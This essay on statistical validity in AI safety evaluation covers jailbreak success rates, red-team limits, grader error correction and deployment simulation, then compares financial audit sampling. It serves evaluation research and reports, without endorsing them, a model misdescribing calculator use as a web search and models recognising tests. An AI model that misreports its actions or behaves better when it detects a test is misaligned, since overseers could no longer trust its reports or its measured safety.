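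Percentages from AI tests often lack a clear population. A common one is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in making a system misbehave. Researchers use it to claim that one system is safer than another, or that one jailbreak (a method of getting around a model's safeguards) works better than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the rate as an estimate of a probability, which has no meaning until someone specifies the distribution of attack goals, the criterion for success and the conditions under which the attacker works. They consider a comparison of two rates meaningful if the two probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate validly measures its probability.

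One of their examples is a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one on the same model. The researchers generated one response per harmful request with the older method. With their own, they generated 392 responses per request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising, and counted a success if that one was harmful. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 attempts produce at least one harmful response 98% of the time. The two percentages measure different events, so the gap between them can't show which jailbreak is better.

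Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They asked for 50 responses to each request, at a setting that makes the output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Many published jailbreaks had scored below 60% on Llama 2.

The sampling unit can cause the same confusion without any jailbreak. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Of 328 test prompts, 4 led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic had generated five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so the share of responses that were harmful is the figure that matters to them, and readers can't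 calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

The population also has to match the claim. One large comparison of jailbreaks used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, and reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and found that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, so a model that answers all ten may be following the policy most of the time.

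### Two assistants and the same 60 failures

Suppose a red team writes 500 prompts for the assistant and gets 60 failures, a rate of 12%. ISA 500 forbids projecting results from items chosen this way. Two versions of the assistant, A and B, illustrate why. Each handles 1,000,000 conversations a month.

In ordinary use, attacks like those the red team wrote account for one conversation in 120,000, and both assistants fail in 12% of those conversations. Assistant B never fails otherwise, so its overall failure rate is 12% of 1 in 120,000, or 1 in 1,000,000. Assistant A also wrongly promises refunds to ordinary customers, often enough to bring its overall rate to 1 in 100. The red team did not try any ordinary refund questions.

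| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in the 500 red-team prompts | 60 | 60 |
| Failure rate in ordinary use | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Failures per month | 10,000 | 1 |

Every red-team result is as likely for A as for B. Any formula that converts 60 failures in 500 prompts into a failure rate must therefore give the same answer for both, although their true rates differ by a factor of 10,000. The best compromise, 1 in 10,000, is wrong by a factor of 100 for each. The red team's 12% is 12 times too high for A and 120,000 times too high for B.

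With 50,000 prompts of the same kind, the red team would know the 12% success rate of its attacks more precisely, but it still could not tell which assistant it was testing. The 12% is also not a safe upper limit on failures in ordinary use, because an assistant with good defences against attacks could fail on 12% of the red team's prompts and on half of all ordinary conversations.

The failure rate in ordinary use is the sum, over all possible inputs, of how often each input occurs multiplied by how often the system fails on it. A red team observes failures only on its own prompts, so it doesn't learn how often such prompts occur in ordinary use or what happens on other inputs. Its success rate also depends on its skill, since a team that chooses its prompts well will often succeed against almost any system.

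Difficult prompts can show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one on those prompts, but there is evidence that the result doesn't carry over well to ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting whether kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common when OpenAI released a new model. One used difficult prompts, taken from real traffic, that had caused misbehaviour before, and the other used a uniform sample of real traffic. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the uniform sample did so 92% of the time.

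### What the 60 failures establish

The 60 failures still prove that the assistant can misbehave in these ways, so the company can no longer claim that it never does. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as a type of "existence proof", and exempt it from their criticism because it involves no measurement.

Kaur quantifies the strength of that proof. If a procedure would wrongly report a reproducible failure with probability ε, then finding one multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the failure by 1/ε. With a 1% chance of a false report, the odds rise a hundredfold. A test without failures hardly changes those odds, however many prompts it includes, because a system capable of a very rare failure would probably pass too.

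If the company cannot accept a failure even once, such as revealing another customer's bank details, it only needs to know that the failure can happen. A low rate in ordinary use is also little reassurance against attackers, who will use whichever prompt works. If one of the 60 prompts spreads online, attacks that used to account for one conversation in 120,000 may become much more common, raising assistant B's failure rate even though the assistant has not changed.

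The auditor can also treat the 500 prompts as a small population of their own. If the developer fixes the assistant and only 5 of the same prompts still cause failures, performance on those prompts has improved. The auditor can also use the failures to decide where to sample next. If 45 of the 60 involved a customer who claimed to have spoken to a manager, the auditor can find all such conversations in the logs, draw some at random and estimate the failure rate among them.

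### Searching with known odds

An auditor can sample suspicious conversations more heavily and still estimate a failure rate, as long as every conversation that could contain a failure has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Suppose an automatic filter flags 2% of the month's conversations, or 20,000, as risky. The auditor draws 200 of these at random and finds 20 failures, then draws 200 at random from the 980,000 unflagged conversations and finds none.

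To estimate the failure rate from the two samples, the auditor should weight each result by the inverse of its probability of selection. Each flagged conversation had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so each failure among them represents 100 conversations. The 20 failures found there represent 2,000 conversations, or 0.2% of the month's traffic. Pooling the samples without weights would give 20 failures in 400, or 5%, which is far too high because half of the pooled sample comes from a fiftieth of the traffic.

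In general, if N is the population size, y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and π is an item's probability of selection, the estimated rate is the sum of y/π over the sample, divided by N. This estimate is unbiased if every failure has some chance of selection. A failure with a 1 in 100 chance appears in one sample out of 100 on average and counts as 100 when it does, so its average count over many samples is 1. A failure with no chance of selection is never counted, so the estimate will be too low on average if there are any of these. Weighting can't turn the red team's 60 failures into a rate, because nobody knows the probability that the team would think of a given prompt, and for most of what customers type it was probably zero.

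The estimate of 0.2% is not very precise. With no failures in the 200 unflagged conversations sampled, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among all unflagged conversations is about 1.5%, or about 14,600 conversations, seven times the projected total for the month. Each unflagged conversation had a 1 in 4,900 chance of selection, so a single failure in that sample would have raised the estimate from 0.2% to about 0.7%. An upper bound for the whole month, allowing for chance in both samples, is a little under 1.9%.

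If the auditor had instead drawn all 400 conversations at random and found one failure, which is about what a rate of 0.2% would produce, the upper bound would have been 1.2%. With the filter, the auditor had 20 failures to study instead of one, but a weaker guarantee. An auditor who mainly needs the guarantee should take more of the sample from the unflagged conversations.

Pinterest uses inverse-probability weighting every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Safety models give each item a risk score, and an item's chance of selection increases with its score and number of views. The system adds a small constant to every score so that even items that look harmless have some chance of selection.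 In three policy areas, sampling by score and views yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

A poor risk score makes such an estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores less accurate in a simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval widened by 27% with moderate damage to the scores and by 63% with severe damage. Relying too heavily on the scores can also widen the interval. Multiplying each item's weight by its score made the interval 46% narrower than ignoring the scores. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few items with tiny chances of selection then had enormous weights in the estimate. Researchers have adapted this method, as importance sampling, to estimate how often language models fail.

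### From last month's logs to next month's use

A random sample of March's conversations shows how the assistant behaved in March. That is enough for a financial auditor, who reports on a period that has ended. People who rely on an AI audit usually want to know how the assistant will behave later, when the developer may have changed the model or its instructions and customers may be asking about other things.

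Williams and colleagues measured how much can go wrong in this step. They took random conversations from an existing ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted the misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The researchers could then compare this forecast with the rate in the model's real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. For the model GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results.

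OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

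To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own real traffic in the test environment. Because these were the right prompts, any remaining difference had to come from the environment, for instance from tools that did not work quite as they do in the real product. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect test environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. An auditor who replays old conversations should therefore worry about the test environment at least as much as about changes in what users ask. This may not hold, as Williams and colleagues also warn, when a new model can do much more than the old one, since users will then ask for different things.

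They also compared their forecasts with the simplest method, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Overall, their forecasts were not significantly better. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its advantage was mostly where the frequency had changed. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The old rate is therefore a tolerable forecast when little changes, but it can't predict a change.

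A system can also behave differently in a test than in real use because the model recognises the test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test, 5.4% of those from real traffic, and 5.1% of the replayed conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a failure rate from a recognisable test will be too low, no matter how carefully the auditor sampled.

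Replaying real conversations has limits too. The study left out business customers, among others, so its rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and still relies on red teams and other targeted tests for rarer failures.

### Graders that miss failures or invent them

Reading 400 conversations is slow, so many developers have a second AI model grade the outputs. Suppose such a grader catches 80% of the assistant's failures and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable conversations. If the true failure rate is 1%, the grader will flag 8,000 of the month's 10,000 failures and 9,900 of the 990,000 acceptable conversations. The apparent rate is 1.79%, and more than half of the flagged conversations are acceptable. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a report on the graders at the educational AI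 company MagicSchool, describes the same problem in practice, where a false-positive rate of 1% is enough for false alarms to outnumber the real failures of a mature product.

An auditor who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. The apparent rate equals the true rate times the share of failures that the grader catches, plus the rate of acceptable outputs times the share it wrongly flags. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

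true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) / (share of failures caught − false-positive rate)

For the assistant, (1.79% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) gives the correct rate, 1%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead uses the same relationship to adjust the pass mark. With this grader, a tolerable rate of 2% becomes an apparent rate of 2.58%. Both methods require people to grade some conversations to measure the grader's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a small set of expert-labeled outputs with a much larger set graded only by a model.

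The correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate when failures are rare. If the grader flags 1.5% of acceptable conversations instead of 1%, the same apparent rate of 1.79% implies a true rate of only 0.4%. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure their grader's errors on items from the same probability sample as the estimate, because a grader may make more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others.

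If a grader flags nothing, its results cannot be corrected to recover the true failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check could fail a conversation only if the assistant crashed, did not answer or broke one of a few fixed rules. In a batch of 220 conversations, an AI judge had noted suspected bugs in 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the check, so the reported failure rate would have been zero whatever the true rate was. Similarly, the PCAOB explains in its discussion of non-sampling risk that asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books cannot reveal debts that the company never recorded.

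A grader may also make different mistakes on different systems, which can distort comparisons between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail 50% of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The grader misses more failures on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

### When a test finds no failures

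Developers often publish test results with no failures as evidence of safety. Kaur calculates how far such a result should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, one in which the harm rate is p and one in which it is lower, at r times p. In most of the examples r is one half. If n independent prompts produce no failures, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

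[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

If there is exactly one failure, they are multiplied by

(1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹

A result with a factor close to 1 is nearly worthless as evidence. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the strongest evidence that one result can provide within a given testing budget. The next table applies the formulas to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The calculations start from the assumption that the two rates are equally likely.

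| Higher rate | Lower rate | Belief in the higher rate after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |

A test without failures is strong evidence for the lower rate when the harm is common, but weak evidence when it is rare, because both systems would probably have passed. Finding no failures and finding one are equally strong evidence when p is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), where p is the higher rate, r is the ratio of the lower rate to the higher, and n is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts and r = 1/2, that is 1.33 in 1,000. Kaur concludes that finding no failures is the stronger evidence above that rate and finding one is stronger below it.

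This conclusion is correct but easy to misread, because the table's first two rows compare two results that both count in the developer's favour. Above twice the crossing rate, or 2.67 in 1,000, a single failure is evidence for the lower rate, because a system with the higher rate would probably have failed more often. Belief therefore falls below 50% in both columns of those rows.

Kaur then reviewed eight public test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. If a model's harm rate is 1 in 100, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a perfect score below 5%, and seven of the eight are large enough. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, a suite needs about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight contains. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would get a perfect score on AdvBench 59% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the harm rate from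 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, a developer would need 3,679 prompts for each model.

The review is about sample sizes. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the suites measure different things, including whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. The calculations also treat prompts as independent, although test writers often produce many variations on one template. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they give about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

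Even a very large suite cannot bound the failure rate in ordinary use unless its prompts represent ordinary use. Kaur argues this by reversing the example of assistants A and B. A system may pass every prompt in the suite and still fail on requests that are rare in the suite but common among customers.

For a red team, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial. A tester who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the answer to the one before, has made one attempt to break the system, not a hundred independent ones. How much a failed campaign shows depends on how well the team can tell unsafe systems from acceptable ones. If the team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break this one multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to match that, if the harm rate to rule out is 1 in 1,000. But if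 the team would also break 85% of acceptable systems, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. A developer can measure how often the team breaks unsafe systems by having it attack a model known to have the flaw. Developers often build such models, but according to Kaur almost none report how often the team succeeds against them.

### What an adaptive search can test

Auditors of AI systems often decide what to test next from what they have just found. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, agree that this kind of search cannot estimate a system's average performance. They show that it can test two hypotheses about groups of inputs that make up at least a set share of the population, such as 5%.

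The "model's null hypothesis" is that the system meets a minimum standard in every such group. Rejecting it means at least one group falls below the standard. The "auditor's null hypothesis" is that the auditor's search will succeed, meaning that from some point within a budget of m tests, every group the auditor selects will be below the standard. Rejecting this second hypothesis means the system has passed this particular audit.

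The method treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the standard is a failure rate of at most 2% in every group that makes up at least 5% of conversations, and the auditor suspects that Portuguese conversations, which make up exactly 5%, fail more often than that. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1, draws Portuguese conversations at random, and bets that 10% of them are failures. Each failure multiplies the stake by 10%/2%, or 5, and each acceptable conversation multiplies it by 90%/98%, or about 0.92. If the assistant meets the standard, the stake cannot grow on average, whichever group the auditor picks next and whenever the auditor stops. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so if it does, the auditor can reject the claim that every group meets the standard. Three failures in the first 24 conversations would be enough.

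With an ordinary significance test, an auditor who checks the result after every conversation and stops as soon as it looks significant will eventually reject even a good system.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language model that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An automated auditor that learned from each result came to concentrate on the weak categories, even though it had no access to the category labels. This is the right way to find a weak group quickly, but it oversamples the weak categories, so nobody could recover the 88% average from the raw results.

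A pass is harder to interpret than a failure because it depends on how well the auditor searched. The two hypotheses become exact opposites only as the budget grows, and only if the auditor's strategy is certain to converge on a failing group whenever one exists. In simulations, systems with a real weakness often passed audits that followed a fixed plan. The auditor also can't declare a pass early. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can do better than chance before the budget of m tests has run out.

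In principle, this kind of search could tell assistants A and B apart. If A's 10,000 monthly failures all occur in the 50,000 Portuguese conversations, the failure rate there is 20%, and the auditor should soon detect it. B has one failure a month, so no group of 50,000 conversations can have a failure rate above 1 in 50,000. The red team could not distinguish them because it wrote its own prompts. In the betting method, the auditor may choose any group but must then draw at random from the real conversations in it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditor writes the inputs instead, the result applies only to the auditor's approximation of the population. A failing group may then be much rarer in real use than the 5% that the test assumes.

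## How financial auditors treat sample errors: experiments, working papers and a survey

The danger of letting an auditor set aside one of the assistant's 4 failures depends on how easily the developer can persuade the auditor. Accepting every explanation more than doubles the risk of incorrect approval. Since 1986, accounting researchers have studied how readily financial auditors accept such explanations by giving them invented errors to judge, reading the files of finished audits and asking large firms about their policies. Regulators who inspect audit firms also publish some relevant figures.

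### Invented errors

Most of the auditors in Burgstahler and Jiambalvo's 1986 study favoured isolating errors that looked unique. Hendriks and colleagues reported similar behaviour in three later studies, although the researchers disagreed about whether the auditors were making a mistake.

Burgstahler and Jiambalvo suspected that auditors isolate errors because the surrounding details make them seem unique. Dusenbury and colleagues tested this in 1994 by separately varying the containment information (whether the error could occur in only one part of the population) and how common the error seemed. If containment information mattered only because it made errors seem unique, it should have had little effect on errors that seemed common. But it strongly affected the auditors' decisions however common the error seemed. Perceived frequency also had an effect.

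This is a more flattering picture of auditors than the one from 1986. An auditor who projects an overtime error only to the payroll may be reasoning well. In *Projecting sample misstatements to audit populations* (1997), Wheeler and colleagues also used auditors' verbal reports and found that auditors rely on containment information. Researchers supply that information in an experiment, but in an audit it often comes from the company, which would like the error to be contained. The experiments therefore show that auditors respond strongly to such information, but they don't show how well auditors check it.

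Whether auditors project an error also seems to depend on where they work. In *The Effects of Audit Structure and Experience on Auditors' Decisions to Isolate Errors*, Hermanson (1997) gave six error scenarios to 141 auditors from five of the Big 6, then the six largest accounting firms. Auditors were more likely to project an error if they worked at a more structured firm, one that prescribes more of the audit method, or had more experience of the task. Hermanson could not assign auditors to firms at random, so people who join structured firms may already be more inclined to follow the rule.

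Control risk, the risk that a company's own checks will let errors through, made no difference to the decisions. This is a little worrying, because when those checks are weak, an error that got past them is more likely to be one of several, and the auditor should need stronger evidence to accept that it is the only one.

Reisch, McKenzie and Friedberg (2003), in *Investigating Error Projection Among State Auditors*, gave 78 US state government auditors four cases each. The cases varied in whether the misstatement was intentional and whether it was systematic. The auditors projected systematic misstatements more often than non-systematic ones, while intent generally made no difference.

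An auditor has good reason to project a systematic error, since whatever caused it will probably cause it again. Errors that follow no system, such as clerks' typing slips, also recur, and a random sample shows roughly how often.

The same applies to language models, whose answers usually involve some randomness. Suppose the assistant has a 1% chance of failing in any conversation, whatever the topic. It will fail in about 10,000 conversations a month, but if the developer replays one of them, it will answer correctly 99% of the time. A developer who can't reproduce a failure has therefore learned very little about whether it was a fluke.

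None of these experiments can show how often auditors isolate errors in practice. The share of errors that participants isolate depends on which errors the researchers invented, just as a red team's success rate depends on which prompts it wrote. Participants also judge a short written case alone, without a client who wants a clean result or a manager who will review the file. The experiments are better evidence of what changes the decision to isolate an error, at least where the researchers assigned participants to conditions.

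### What the files of real audits contain

In *An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors*, Elder and Allen (1998) used files from audits by three large firms to examine errors in inventory and accounts receivable (money that customers owe). US standards already required auditors to project such errors, but the auditors often did not. Their most common documented reason was that the error was immaterial, meaning too small to matter.

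An error that is small in the sample can be large in the projection. Suppose an auditor using value-weighted selection samples one euro in every 10,000, and one of the sampled euros belongs to a €100 invoice that should not exist. That euro is entirely wrong, so the error projects to €10,000. If the same €100 error were in a €5,000 invoice, the sampled euro would be 2% wrong and the error would project to €200, so the auditor can't judge the projected error from the €100 alone.

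Elder and Allen also found that the auditors did not explicitly consider sampling risk when they projected errors. The true total error can exceed the acceptable limit even when the projection is below it.

Auditors were also less likely to project errors they considered contained. Elder and Allen suggest that auditors use containment to resolve large errors, which they cannot call immaterial. An auditor who may dismiss small errors as immaterial and large ones as contained has a reason to leave almost any error out of the projection. But the files don't show whether these were the real reasons, because auditors write their documentation knowing that someone will review it, and may decide first and look for a justification afterwards.

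In *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, Durney, Elder and Glover (2014) analysed 160 uses of audit sampling at one large firm, all after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB and tightened the rules for company accounts. Errors were smaller and less frequent than in earlier research, samples were larger, and auditors followed the standards more closely when evaluating the errors they found. Durney and colleagues conclude that the older criticisms of audit sampling may not be a serious concern for most applications.

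The comparison covers different firms as well as different periods, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new law. The firm that supplied the data may already have been better than others. Low error rates also help, and this has little to do with judgment, since an auditor who finds no errors has nothing to project. In a review of research on audit sampling, Elder and colleagues (2013) similarly say that auditors sometimes fail to project errors, but that low error rates may make some of the problems with sampling less serious.

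This might reassure an AI developer whose system rarely fails, but when failures are rare, how each one is treated matters more. The result of the assistant's audit, for example, depended on whether the failure count was 4 or 3.

### What the large firms allow

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national sampling experts of six international accounting firms, including the Big 4. All six said their firms generally require auditors to project errors. Policies on anomalies varied widely. One firm prohibits auditors from treating an error as an anomaly. The expert at another said that its auditors do so in less than half of the cases in which they sample amounts, and that they need not consult anyone outside the audit team. A third firm's policy fell between these two.

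"Less than half" is one expert's impression rather than a count, and it could mean 40% or 4%, but it is far from the "extremely rare circumstances" of ISA 530. The lack of outside consultation is a clearer problem, because the people who decide whether to isolate an error are also the people who must do the extra work if they project it. Christensen and colleagues recommended that the US standards address anomalies specifically, but the PCAOB's standard still does not.

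The survey also suggests how much one isolated error could matter. For tests of controls, the firms usually plan for no deviations, and their stated inputs imply samples ranging from 22 items (for a tolerable rate of 10% at 90% confidence) to 59 (for 5% at 95%). Two experts said a team that finds a deviation can double the sample and accept the control if it finds no others. The table shows the risk of accepting a control whose true deviation rate is exactly the tolerable rate. The middle column assumes that a team doubles its sample after finding one deviation, and the last column assumes that it always finds a reason to exclude one deviation.

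| Planned sample | Accept only if no deviations | Double the sample after one deviation | Leave one deviation out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 items, tolerable rate 10% | 10% | 12% | 34% |
| 59 items, tolerable rate 5% | 5% | 6% | 20% |

Doubling the sample slightly increases the risk, while leaving out one deviation more than triples it. The effect is larger than it was for the assistant because these samples are so small that the guarantee holds only if the auditor finds no deviations.

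Another expert told Christensen and colleagues that the firm does not usually expand such samples, because "it is likely that we will continue to discover deviations". The firm's auditors usually do more work on the amounts in the accounts instead. The expert assumes that a deviation in the sample represents others outside it, which is also the reasoning behind projection.

#### Two ways to project the same error

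The firms also calculate projections differently. Ratio projection applies the sample's error per dollar to the whole population, while difference projection applies the sample's average error per item. Suppose 1,000 invoices are worth $1,000,000 in total. The auditor samples 50 worth $100,000, twice the average value per invoice, and finds $3,000 of errors. The error is 3% of the sampled value, so the ratio method projects $30,000. The error is $60 per sampled invoice, so the difference method projects $60,000. One of the six firms requires its auditors to calculate both and use the larger. Another prefers the ratio method but allows the difference method when errors relate more to whether a transaction happened than to its value.

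A tester who measures the cost of refunds the assistant wrongly promised has the same choice of methods and could pick whichever gives the smaller figure, so it would be sensible to choose the method before the test.

Several experts told Christensen and colleagues that audit teams struggle with this. One said that "most auditors cannot manually recalculate the projection" and do not understand which errors make it large. The survey is good evidence about official policy because the respondents were the people responsible for that policy, but audit teams don't necessarily follow it.

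#### Why the samples are so small

Financial auditors can often accept a weak sample because they have other evidence. The six firms reported confidence levels as low as 30% for some tests of amounts, and most of their samples contained between 10 and 100 items. The auditor of the assistant would need 18 conversations without a failure to be 30% confident that the failure rate was below 2%, and 149 to be 95% confident.

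*Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023), by the UK regulator, the FRC, examines the methods of seven large firms and describes how they combine several kinds of evidence. In its example, an auditor who needs 90% confidence gets 60% from tests of controls and the remaining 30% from a sample. But confidence levels don't add up like this if the two tests are independent. The first would miss a serious problem 40% of the time and the second 70% of the time, so both would miss it 28% of the time, which leaves 72% confidence. An AI auditor who uses similarly small samples should be cautious about adding confidence levels this way.

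### What inspectors find

Audit regulators regularly inspect audit firms' files. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Reviews Four Years of Audit Firm Deficiencies* reports that the PCAOB's inspections of eight large US firms between 2004 and 2007 found deficiencies in audit sampling, among many other areas. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) collects inspection results from around the world. Its *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) covers the six largest international audit networks. Inspectors looked at sampling in 420 audits of listed companies and other public-interest entities, and found at least one significant deficiency in 46 of them (11%), up from 7% in the 2021 survey.

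Very few of these deficiencies concerned projection. The 57 sampling findings in the 2025 survey divide as follows.

| Deficiency | Findings |
|---|---|
| Sample too small | 24 |
| Unsuitable procedures, or no suitable alternative when one was necessary | 16 |
| Biased or unrepresentative sample | 11 |
| Failure to investigate the cause of errors and project them | 6 |

The four previous surveys had 5, 11, 3 and 8 findings of the last kind. We can't conclude from these figures that auditors now nearly always project the errors they find, because IFIAR does not report how many of the 420 audits had a sample with errors in it. Six failures would be a good record if 300 audits had such samples, but a terrible one if only 20 did. The category also combines two requirements, so some of the six auditors may have projected an error without investigating its cause.

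The 11% can't be projected to all audits, because inspectors don't generally choose audits at random. In a report on one firm, the PCAOB (2026) warns that the audits it selects are not necessarily a representative sample of that firm's work.

A change in the results over time is also hard to interpret. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School, 2026) reports that the share of inspected Ernst & Young audits with a serious deficiency fell from 37% in the 2023 inspections to 28% in 2024 and 5% in the most recent cycle. Based on 64 inspected audits, the article puts the odds that chance explains the improvement at 1 in 6,000. That calculation treats the audits as a random sample. Even if it is right, the article leaves open whether the auditors improved or the PCAOB changed how it inspects them. An AI developer has the same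 problem if its measured failure rate drops after it changes its grading model.

The FRC's review found that all seven firms had a method for projecting errors. But in several of the eight inspections that the FRC drew on, the audit team had recorded its sample as random when it had chosen items haphazardly, without any structured technique. In some cases this led to potentially inaccurate projections. Christensen and colleagues had found that five of the six firms in their survey permitted haphazard selection for tests of controls, and that only one of those five required a larger sample to compensate. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake by scrolling through the assistant's logs, clicking on 400 conversations and calling them a random sample. Even without intending to favour any kind of conversation, the evaluator would probably skip the very long ones.

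Sampling problems appear to be common at smaller firms. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland found breaches of ISA 530 at 64% of its visits in 2024 (ICAS, *Common findings from the 2024 audit monitoring visits*). *Common findings from the 2025 audit monitoring visits* (Lavender, 2026) still lists sampling among the most common breaches, but it covers only 18 visits. A breach could concern any part of the standard.

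ICAEW, its counterpart in England and Wales, lists more specific concerns, including very small samples with no justification, samples that auditors made smaller by relying on other evidence that did not exist, and methods that gave a material part of the population no chance of selection. The last problem undermines a projection regardless of what errors the auditor finds.

### A larger sample from a biased process

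A larger random sample was the best remedy for the assistant's inconclusive result, but it doesn't help when the evidence itself leaves something out. Auditors don't always recognise the difference. Mauldin and Wolfe (2013), in *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?*, tested this with 81 senior auditors from one Big 4 firm, with an average of three and a half years of experience.

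The auditors read about a company that builds automated production systems under contracts that often last more than a year. It records revenue in proportion to the share of a contract's expected total cost it has already incurred. Suppose a contract is worth $20 million, and the company has spent $6 million and expects to spend another $6 million. The contract is half complete, so the company records $10 million in revenue. If its engineers forget $2 million of the remaining costs, the contract appears to be 60% complete and the company records $12 million.

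Mauldin and Wolfe told every participant that an inexperienced engineer in the case had replaced an experienced one and skipped some required steps, so the cost estimates were consistently too low and the company's revenue was overstated. The original audit plan was to check a sample of the engineers' cost reports. Participants rated whether checking more of the same reports would be enough.

A larger sample would not be sufficient, because auditors can't find a cost in a report if the engineer left it out. All five audit partners whom Mauldin and Wolfe consulted agreed. Yet 26 of the 79 auditors who answered the question (33%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 43%) considered a larger sample sufficient.

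Some participants had also read that the original test was complete and had found nothing wrong. The larger sample satisfied 12 of the 44 auditors who had read this and 14 of the 35 who had not, a difference that chance could easily explain.

#### Would training help?

Everyone then read a two-page tutorial explaining that a larger sample can reduce noise but not bias, and answered again. Of the 26 who had been wrong, 14 had not seen the reassuring results, and 8 of those changed their minds. None of the 12 who had seen the results did. Mauldin and Wolfe conclude that the results had convinced those 12 that the company's process worked.

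That may be right, but the groups are small, and the 12 may have been more stubborn to begin with, since a smaller share of their group had made the mistake. If nobody switched from the right answer to the wrong one, 6 of 35 auditors in one group were still wrong, compared with 12 of 44 in the other, which is a much less striking contrast.

After the tutorial, 76 of the 81 auditors correctly answered a direct question about what kind of evidence a biased process requires, but 18 still considered the larger sample sufficient in the case itself. At least 13 auditors therefore knew the rule but failed to apply it a few minutes later, which seems more troubling than the previous result.

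Experience did not prevent this mistake either. Auditors who knew this type of accounting well did no better than the others, and 4 of 14 managers, who averaged about nine years in the profession, made it too. Hermanson had found that experience made auditors more likely to project errors, but that was experience with the specific task, and the auditors were making a different decision.

#### Choosing another test

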